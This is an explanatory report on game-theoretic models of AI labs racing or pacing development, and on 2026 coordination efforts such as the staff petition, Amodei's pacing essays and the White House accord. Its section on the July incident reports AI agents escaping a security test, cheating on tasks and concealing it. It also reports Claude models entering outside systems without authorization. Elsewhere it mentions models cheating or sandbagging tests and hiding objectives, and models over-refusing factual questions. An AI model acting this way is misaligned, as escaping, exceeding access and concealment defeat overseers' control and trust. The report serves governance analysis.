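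Competition is also a poor safeguard when failures appear only after a company has been rewarded. Lion Air ordered 201 Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2011, more than five years before the FAA certified the model and almost seven before the first crash. Many AI failures appear sooner. If a new model is rude or unreliable, customers complain within days, and the lab can correct it before losing much business. But a lab could earn money for years from a model that hides its objectives before anyone discovers the problem. And if thieves have already copied a model, the lab can't repair the damage afterwards the way protein researchers often did.

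Inspection can counteract these pressures if the test is hard to fake. New York audited its emissions-testing stations nearly 7,000 times in 2010 and revoked 66 licences, yet stations with more rivals were still more lenient. This was mainly true for cars built before 2001, because mechanics could clear the fault records in their engine computers more easily. Extra rivals had almost no effect for newer cars, which faced a stricter version of the test. Tightening the standard without fixing the test may achieve less. *Discretion and manipulation by experts* (Pierce and Snyder) found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. AI tests have a further weakness, because the model itself may cheat or deliberately underperform.

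The effect of competition among inspectors also depends on who chooses them. Bennett and colleagues cite a study of credit-rating agencies, which are paid by the companies whose bonds they rate. When a third agency entered the market, ratings rose and became less accurate. AI labs can mostly decide which outside testers to invite, so more competition among testers could make inspections more lenient unless someone other than the lab assigned the testers.

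## When would a self-interested lab slow down, and when would it speed up?

Customers, staff and inspectors can push a lab towards safety, and it may also have selfish reasons to slow down. A disaster could end its profits, and it would lose less by waiting if its rivals waited too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join it. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be "very hard" to get. The economists Fudenberg and Koh start from these remarks in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask what makes coordination so difficult.

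### When pacing pays

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race at full speed). A safety threshold, the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a steady rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits has a hazard rate of *λ*. Racing adds *α* to the growth rate of a firm's own profit and subtracts *β* from its rival's. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms gain when they advance together.

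Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. They can pace, which means that both move at speed *g* and never meet the danger, or they can race and leave the threshold further behind every year. In the simplest case, the hazard above the threshold is constant. With a discount rate *r*, each dollar of current annual profit is then worth

1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) if both firms pace, and

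1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*) if both race.

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

With a discount rate of 0.10 a year, a safety threshold that rises at half the maximum speed (*g* = 0.5), and *α* − *β* = 0.06, the cutoff is a hazard of 0.03, or roughly a 3% chance of disaster a year. Pacing is worth 14.3 times current profit. Racing is worth only 11.1 times current profit if the hazard is 0.05, but 20 times if it is 0.01.

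### Why preferring to pace is not enough

At a hazard of 0.05, both firms would rather pace, but they may still race. If one firm expects the other to race whatever happens, its best reply is to race too. If it slowed down alone from a level start, its rival would still cross the threshold, so the slower firm would face the same hazard with lower profits.

A firm that is slightly ahead has more influence because it can hold the frontier at the threshold until its rival catches up. This lowers its profit growth by (1 − *g*)*α* and removes the hazard for a while. The leader will therefore slow down, even if its rival always races, when *λ* is above the model's upper cutoff of (1 − *g*)*α*. The lower cutoff uses *α* − *β* instead of *α* because, when both firms slow down, each keeps some profit that it would have lost to the other's progress. If *α* is 0.12 and *β* is 0.06, the two cutoffs are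 0.03 and 0.06.

| Hazard per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Which of the two is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14.3 | 20.0 | Racing only |
| 0.05 | 14.3 | 11.1 | Both |
| 0.07 | 14.3 | 9.1 | Pacing only |

In the middle row, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Both firms can keep pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other races. The threat is credible because racing is in a firm's own interest once its rival is racing.

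Pacing still requires the leader to let its rival catch up, and a firm with a big lead may refuse. At a hazard of 0.035, the formulas imply that a leader at the threshold will wait for a rival that is up to about 15 months of work behind. With a larger lead, it would keep racing. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, a big lead makes the leader safer because it only has to finish first. In this model, the lead earns money every year, so the leader wants to keep it.

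Delay also makes agreement harder. If both firms are already above the threshold, they must stop completely until safety catches up. At a hazard of 0.05, two evenly matched firms would wait up to about 3.6 years, but would race if safety needed longer.

Faster safety research helps in this model by lowering both cutoffs. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, they fall to 0.012 and 0.024, because a firm that paces can then move almost as fast as one that races. Gan's racing labs, by contrast, responded to better safety research partly by going faster.

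These growth rates are illustrative and probably too low for today's labs. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose about sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026. If *α* − *β* were 0.5, the lower cutoff would be a hazard of 0.25, or about a 22% chance of disaster within a year. The model assumes that growth continues forever, which exaggerates the cost of pacing during a temporary boom. Even so, a lab growing this quickly would have to see a much higher risk of disaster than a firm in a mature industry before it preferred to pace. The model also assumes that both firms know where the safety threshold is. Real labs disagree about that, and a lab that believes its models are still below the threshold has no reason to slow down.

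### A lab that needs money soon

With a constant hazard, the discount rate cancels out of both cutoffs. It matters when the hazard grows as a race goes on, because an impatient firm gives less weight to the more dangerous later years. If the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily, then using the other numbers above and a discount rate of 10%, pacing beats racing when each year of racing adds more than about 0.27 percentage points to the annual hazard. With a discount rate of 30%, the threshold is about 0.9 points.

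A lab that must pay for chips next year has less reason to slow down. The large commitments that Anthropic and OpenAI have made to suppliers could therefore make them less willing to do so, even if their leaders' views of the danger stayed the same. Investors content to wait for profits would have the opposite effect.

### How much trust a lab needs

Askell and colleagues name five factors that make cooperation between labs more likely:

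- the labs trust each other;
- they gain a lot if all of them are careful;
- a careful lab loses little if the others are not;
- a careless lab gains little from the others' care;
- all of them lose heavily if none is careful.

The last four correspond to the four payoffs in the stag hunt described at the start, where a lab had to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival would be careful before being careful itself was worthwhile. Changing any one of these payoffs by two points in the helpful direction lowers that threshold to one-half. For example, a government could compensate a lab that was careful when its rival was not, raising its payoff from −5 to −3.

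The more rivals a lab has, the more it must trust each one to justify slowing down. Suppose that a single careless lab is enough to cause the accident. A lab that is 85% sure that each of three rivals will be careful, and treats their choices as independent, is only 61% sure that all three will be. That is below the two-thirds required in the two-lab game, so the lab should go fast, even though its trust in each rival is above that threshold.

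Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models a race in which a firm that stops can never restart, and each firm may suspect that its rival is of a type that never stops. When stopping is always worthwhile if the rival stops too, the outcome depends on trust. If trust is low, suspicion alone makes every equilibrium a race that ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

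### What rivals can see

A firm can secretly break a pacing agreement if it can hide its best models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a case in which a firm's progress becomes visible, and starts to earn money, only after a fixed lag. A firm that cheats can race during the lag while its rival still paces, and it keeps the resulting lead after the rival finds out. A longer lag therefore increases the gain from cheating.

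The length of lag that pacing can survive depends heavily on the danger. With the growth rates used above, the paper's formula gives these limits:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.031 | just under 6 months |
| 0.035 | about 2.5 years |
| 0.05 | about 14 years |

Labs can't sustain pacing if the hazard is below 0.03, even with perfect visibility, but they can sustain it at 0.06 or more, however long the lag. Openness about internal models therefore matters most when labs see the hazard as barely large enough to justify pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators to shorten the lag.

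Better monitoring can also discourage firms from stopping early. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm would prefer to stop second. If a firm can find out fairly soon that its rival has stopped, it is tempted to keep going until it has proof. At moderate trust, better monitoring can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms stop early, and detection must become even faster to restore it.

Knowing how capable a rival is affects a race differently from knowing whether it has kept a promise. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends Armstrong's model to two states and adds luck, so that the better performer usually wins but not always. In this model, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead.

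Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive a small lead is. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' worked example, where states' capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, public information is safer when a performance lead of 0.1 gives less than about a 65% chance of winning, and secrecy is safer when it gives more. If labs are competing for a long series of modest advantages, they should probably reveal more. If they expect one system to decide the contest, rankings that show them nearly tied may make the race less safe.

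Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the harm secrecy can do with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated the size of their arsenal, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build missiles, and when it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The example shows that the mechanism is possible, but it doesn't test the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their cases to fit it.

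### Rivals that are behind

A lab that falls behind may give up, or it may gamble by cutting corners on safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states racing to use a dangerous technology. A laggard in the model takes this gamble only if it is both capable and very hostile to the leader, because cutting corners is then its best chance of winning. In that case, the shared danger falls if the laggard catches up.

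A leader should therefore worry less about a distant rival, or one that could accept second place, than about a bitter rival that is just close enough to catch up. The leader might even reduce the danger by helping that rival. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) considers a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. AI labs would struggle to make a similar deal because much of what makes an AI model useful also makes it dangerous.

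### What the loser gets

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms become more willing to slow down as the danger rises. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, however, the players race no matter how large the disaster would be, and a greater danger can increase their expected loss without stopping the race.

Suppose that deploying an advanced AI costs 10, that the AI has an 80% chance of working safely, and that each of two players loses 100 in a disaster. The expected loss from a disaster is 20 for each player, whoever deploys, so it doesn't affect the choice between going first and going second. If the winner takes everything, going first is better whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is worth more than 37.5, since 80% of 37.5 just covers the cost of 10 and the expected loss of 20.

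If the prize is worth between 12.5 and 37.5, a player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. The paper calls this range the "suicide region". If a disaster costs 200 instead of 100, the region runs from 12.5 to 62.5.

Giving the loser a share of the prize can eliminate the region where a player rushes into a deployment that it expects to lose from. With the original numbers, a 40% share does this by making both thresholds 62.5. The promise to share has to be believable, as with the windfall clause described earlier.

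A lab that thinks it is more careful than its rival has a further reason to hurry. Suppose it believes that its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%. Going first then reduces its expected loss from a disaster by 10 units, which covers the entire cost of deployment, so it would go first even if the prize were worth nothing. If both labs think this way, each hurries to keep the other from deploying a system it considers less safe.

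The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about what a rival does when a player holds back. In the suicide-region model, the rival deploys the same dangerous technology anyway. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the rival may hold back too, which removes the danger. Early in a race, inspectors can make it safer to hold back by showing that no rival is close to deployment. Near the end, an inspection that shows a rival is about to win may instead make the others speed up.

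### People and language models in a race game

Few experiments have tested these ideas. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each player chose "safe" development, which moved them one step forward, or "unsafe" development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, or the two split it if they were level. But a player who won or tied could lose everything. The probability of this rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

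Players had a strong temptation to make unsafe moves. In a nine-round game, the average length, each player earns 59 if both are always safe. If both are always unsafe, each can expect 61 when the maximum risk is 10%, 27 when it is 60%, and 7 when it is 90%. But a player who makes a single unsafe move against a rival who is always safe wins the whole prize and earns about 99 on average, even at the highest risk level.

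Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose safety more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. People's general attitude to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. Among players who had just chosen safe development and were level with their rival, the odds of choosing unsafe development were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. This fits the models in which one lab's rushing leads others to rush. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players were safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter in one analysis, but the effect was not statistically significant in another. Fernández Domingos and Han also point out that players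 risked only their own winnings. The experiment therefore can't show how people behave when a disaster would hit everyone.

AI models play the same game in very different ways. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with the human players over the first five rounds.

| Player | Share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
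| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Pham and colleagues had GPT-5-nano play races with three to five players. It chose unsafe development 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When they told it to play an executive who liked risk, it chose unsafe development more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%). They found no consistent effect of adding players.

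These results are better evidence of how prompts affect models than of how labs race. In a separate check, Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the game only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues sensibly warn against treating a model's choices as strategy when it may not be following the game. A lab that asked such a model whether to race could get a different answer by rewording the question.

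### Labs outside the agreement

An agreement among the leading American labs would leave out Chinese labs and independent developers of downloadable (open-weight) models. In Arena's ranking for November 2026, the best Chinese model was only 39 points behind the best American one, though the gap may be wider on hard tasks.

When leading labs agree to slow down, the important measure of their lead over outsiders is time. However sharply they slow, they gain only as much extra time as that lead before the outsiders catch up. Suppose the outsiders are six months behind and keep going at full speed. If the leaders slow to half speed, the outsiders catch up after 12 months, during which the leaders make six months' worth of full-speed progress. If the leaders slow to three-quarters speed, it takes 24 months, during which they make 18 months' worth. In both cases, safety researchers gain six months.

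The gain could be larger if outsiders progress partly by imitation, because a slower leader would leave them less to copy. It could also be smaller, because an outsider's model may be dangerous before it reaches the frontier. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that only the most capable firm creates danger, but in practice a model with weak safeguards can help criminals even if it is a year behind. If its weights are open, no later agreement can recall it.

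A small gap between American and Chinese labs strengthens the argument that American labs would give up their lead for little gain in safety if they slowed down. It also strengthens the case for including Chinese labs in the agreement. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, where fear of a shared disaster could then restrain both. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a similar case for governments that choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. A front-runner that is sure of winning might race, but uncertainty about the technology can leave neither side sure that it would win.

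If the leaders are far ahead, they can slow down for a while by themselves without losing their lead, and competition from China becomes a weaker excuse for haste. But customers would have fewer good alternatives, which strengthens the complaint that a slowdown protects incumbents. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among those who worry that government intervention would mainly protect the leading firms' profits. That complaint is weaker when outsiders are close behind and free to compete. If a government forced the outsiders to slow down too, the agreement would be safer, but the incumbents would also be more secure.

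The table brings together the conditions that push a lab in each direction.

| Condition | Pushes a lab to slow down | Pushes a lab to speed up | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of lead | Rivals are too far behind to win by cutting safety | A rival is close, or is hostile and just within reach | A leader may race on because it doesn't want a distant rival to catch up |
| Perceived danger | The danger is high and the lab's restraint would reduce it | The danger seems low, or the lab expects a rival to cause the same disaster | A lab that thinks it is the safest may hurry because the danger is high |
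| Visibility | Rivals can quickly see each other's internal progress | A lab can build a lead in secret | If a small lead is decisive, learning that a rival is close makes both cut safety |
| Number of rivals | There are few, and all are in the agreement | There are many, or a strong one stays outside | Extra rivals that are far behind may change little |
| Share of the prize left for the loser | Second place is still worth a lot | The winner takes almost everything | Sharing fails if labs doubt that the winner will pay |
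| Need for money | The lab and its investors can wait for profits | The lab must earn more soon to pay its suppliers | Impatience matters less if the danger doesn't grow during the race |

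## Have rival labs managed to share safety work or slow down together?

Rival labs have exchanged safety findings since 2023, but no agreement limits how fast any of them may develop AI. They came closest to one in September 2026, when leaders of four American labs publicly endorsed a slower pace. Less than three weeks later, the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers controls and audits but does not limit the pace of development. Individual labs imposed most of the 2026 delays on themselves.

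### Sharing without slowing down

The Frontier Model Forum is the labs' main consortium for safety work. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its public reports mostly describe what members already do. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), for example, covers safeguards against models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out advanced cyberattacks, or that could improve themselves. In 2025 the members also agreed to warn each other privately about new dangers, such as a trick that gets past a model's filters. Outsiders can't read these warnings, so it is hard to tell how much difference they have made.

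In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on models the other had already released, with some outer safeguards switched off, and both published their results in August. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved at least as well as its own overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more often and made more mistakes. The exchange was a real check because neither lab chose the tests for its own models. But it came too late to delay a launch, and neither lab had promised to act on the results.

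The two companies cooperated again on 5 December 2026, in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. Both also moved up their own switch to newer encryption standards to the first half of 2027. Outsiders will be able to check whether they meet that date, though they can't check most of what the labs share.

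A lab gives up little when it warns a rival about an attack, because the warning improves the rival's filters without making its models more capable. The lab that gives the warning also benefits, since a disaster at one company could bring new laws for all of them. Labs also give up little by exchanging tests of released models, which any customer can already use. In the cryptography case, neither company gave away a lead, because both had made similar discoveries.

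Labs find it harder to share safety work when it reveals their plans. A rival that tests an unreleased model learns what is coming and roughly when. Training methods are also sensitive, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it sell better. A promise to slow down is the hardest to secure, because slowing down costs each lab revenue and rivals can't verify it from outside.

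### The July incident and the staff statement

The OpenAI agents that escaped from a security test in July 2026 worked as a large group. One of their targets was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open AI models. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the agents organized themselves to break out, cheated on their tasks and concealed what they had done. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the incident and published their findings in August.

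The incident did little financial damage and hurt nobody, but other labs had reason to worry that something similar could happen to them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered outside systems without authorization, and a testing incident at Meta. A lab that expects to have such an accident itself needs less trust in its rivals before it chooses to be careful.

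The employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared the same month. It lists 1,171 signatories, slightly fewer than Axios reported. They include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any lab to slow down yet, but argued that the world might soon need that option and did not have it.

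Such a statement binds nobody, but it can still help. A lab that would be careful if its rivals were careful needs to know that they would do the same. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms for it before the government became involved. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote in his comment that going slower would give everyone time, but that nobody was willing to stop alone.

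### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026) proposed a way round that obstacle in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He wrote that two things had changed his mind about slowing down. First, AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. Second, the July incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents might attempt. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

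Amodei also answered an old objection to slowing down, that labs would not know what to do with the time. He thinks the objection was right in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own for long. Current models do both, so researchers can study these behaviors directly. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

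The plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. Every frontier lab takes in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to its models, processes and staff. They check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
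3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Anthropic committed to the first step, giving evaluators access to the lab, whatever its rivals did. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. It makes sense to start there, because labs can't rely on a limit on the pace of development until somebody can detect violations. But a rival's behaviour will change only if it learns what the evaluators found. If evaluators report a broken commitment only to the lab's own managers, that improves safety at the lab but doesn't reassure anyone else.

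For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require governments to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI can improve itself. He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with a deterrent. The comparison only partly holds, because a country that falls behind in AI may worry that it can't catch up, and software is harder to count than missiles.

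### Nine hours of agreement

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. on a Saturday and that three rival lab leaders responded the same day. An hour after publication, Musk, whose company xAI had become SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 p.m., Altman agreed that labs needed to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m., Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

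None of the four had named a speed, a starting date or a way to measure progress, and an agreement would have to consist mostly of those details. Altman went furthest, calling the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promising that OpenAI would follow. He also said that his company didn't have to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

In January, Hassabis and Amodei had been willing to slow down if everyone else would, and by September the heads of two more labs had expressed a similar wish. That is useful information in a stag hunt, but the endorsements did not commit any lab to slowing down. A lab that intended to keep racing would have had just as much reason to endorse a slowdown, since its rivals might then slow down. Martin thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without assurance that the other would not take advantage. Investors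 took the idea seriously enough for AI shares to fall the following week.

Competition from China also limited what the four could promise. Amodei accepted that American labs could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese labs, or the Chinese labs would pull ahead. Berkowitz noted that nobody in China was having a similar moment of alarm.

### The White House chooses self-policing

The Trump administration did not want a slowdown. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the administration presented its own response on 29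 September, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

That response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI on the same day. Trump signed it with Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk of xAI, Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text, which calls for four layers of controls and audits at each company.

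| Layer | What the company promises | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and to stop them from hacking other systems | Which result should stop a model |
| Internal checking team | To confirm that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | What happens if executives overrule the team |
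| Outside auditor or evaluator | To have an independent body assess whether the controls work | Who chooses and pays the auditor, and what it may see |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and see that problems are fixed | What the directors should do if a fix would delay a launch |

Some of this improves on ordinary launch testing. The first layer starts during training, well before launch, and the fourth lets evaluators reach directors without going through the chief executive. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. For a lab with little internal review, the four layers could mean substantial new work.

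But the accord has no penalties, and no public body checks whether the companies comply. According to Mascellino, Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted only that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law over time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

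The accord also doesn't limit speed. Two signatories, Meta and Nvidia, were not among the four labs whose leaders had endorsed pacing on 12 September. Nvidia sells the chips that labs use to compete, so it had a reason to prefer audits to a slowdown. The weaker promise probably made it easier to get more companies to sign.

Gan, whose model of the takeoff period was described earlier, judges that the accord does not slow the race. In the model, labs hurry because of the hazard externality and the contest for the prize. Better audits would change neither, though they could still make each month of development less dangerous.

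The administration was no keener on Amodei's third step. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that within days of the accord, Trump rejected those calls despite progress at a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping. The White House did agree with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November. A hotline can stop one side from misreading an accident as an attack, but it doesn't give either side a reason to slow down.

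### What an enforceable limit would involve

Researchers had already proposed several speed limits that the accord could have included. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written in the week after the employees' petition appeared, describes four ways a government could enforce one.

The simplest way for rivals to slow down together would be a temporary pause. Companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training better models. They could still earn money, and an inspector would only have to check how the computing power was being used. But staff could keep looking for more efficient methods, and companies might prepare training data before the pause began.

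A looser version would reserve at least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving up to 5% for making models more capable. In Gan's model, which suggests how much this might slow progress, labs that spend 3.1% of their computing power on capability research, instead of 50%, take about twice as long to get through takeoff.

A lab could cheat by labelling capability research as safety research, and regulators would struggle to tell the two apart. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the results of the work they do with the safety share, along with most of the code. A company that used this share to improve its models would then fund the work itself and give its competitors the benefit. But publication would also make labs reluctant to test their best secret methods in this research. The project would therefore begin with a 5% safety share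 and raise it only if it produced safety results without speeding up capabilities too much.

Another option is to let companies automate AI research only with older models, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow progress most when AI was contributing most to research. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development would probably object to the rule less, since they expect it to have little effect.

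The fourth option limits risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe, and each company would have to keep its risk below a ceiling. In the project's example, the ceiling averages about 1% per month for each of three companies, which the forecasters admit is extremely high. The combined risk would reach 40% after about 17 months. For comparison, American regulators allow an aircraft a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The ceiling reflects only what the forecasters think the United States could achieve while staying ahead of China, given a 75% risk at full speed.

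A risk ceiling would reward a lab for choosing a safer but slower method, whereas a limit on computing power would treat careful and careless labs alike. But a risk ceiling depends on estimates that nobody can check against experience, and companies would press the assessors to lower them. A limit on computing power is cruder but easier to inspect, which probably matters more for a first agreement between labs that distrust each other.

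### What Anthropic did alone

By late November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei also called for legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the whole frontier. He still rejected a complete stop as neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

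Anthropic took several steps towards these principles without waiting for a law. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

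The third measure is an experimental waiting period. For the first 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. This is much weaker than the rule Anthropic recommends for everybody. As Parekh points out, Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

A 14-day wait delays research by less than 14 days, because the lab keeps working with its previous model. Suppose the new model would make research *m* times as fast as the old one does. A wait of *w* days then costs

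*w* × (1 − 1/*m*) days.

A 14-day wait sets research back by 2.8 days if the new model is 1.25 times as useful for research as the old one, and by seven days if it is twice as useful. The loss recurs with every new model, so it adds up when models arrive quickly and each is much better than the last, which is also when slowing down is most useful.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model to estimate how long such a rule would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds human abilities. The table compares their results with the project's own estimate for the postponed training run, from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

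| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Training run postponed by at least six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later (median) |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later |

The postponed run has little effect, probably because it happens only once and other research continues at Anthropic and at other labs. The waiting period would achieve less than the table suggests if only Anthropic observed it, since a rival could reach superintelligence first. Even the 60-day rule gains only about a third of a year, well short of the year or two Amodei hoped for.

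These estimates come from one family of models and depend on how much AI contributes to its own development, which nobody can measure well. They also omit some benefits of a pause. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a security flaw, that may prevent thieves from stealing the next model, even if superintelligence arrives no later. To judge the delay, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic changed during it, which the embedded evaluators could find out.

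Anthropic's steps may also matter as a precedent, because rivals can no longer claim that a leading lab would never voluntarily postpone a training run. It is uncertain whether this will make any other lab slow down. OpenAI paused in August and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September for its own reasons, and neither decision was part of an agreement.

### Would a year or two be enough?

People who fear AI most were among those least impressed by Amodei's proposal to slow down. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver has to stop. He took Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow down to 50, then revised the figure to 85 after the second. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude remain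 once AI starts improving itself rapidly. A 14-day wait for each would total 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because research continues during each wait.

Lifland approves of the direction but disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety needs. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower development, because researchers are not close to knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. He would resume only if China were determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

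Much of this dispute depends on how hard alignment is. If two years of work on current models would solve most of it, a slowdown by American labs alone might be enough, and a long pause would waste the benefits of AI and risk giving China the lead. If the work takes ten years, a slowdown of a few months makes little difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland's longer estimate is also a judgment, since nobody has aligned a superintelligent system.

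### Safety before a share sale

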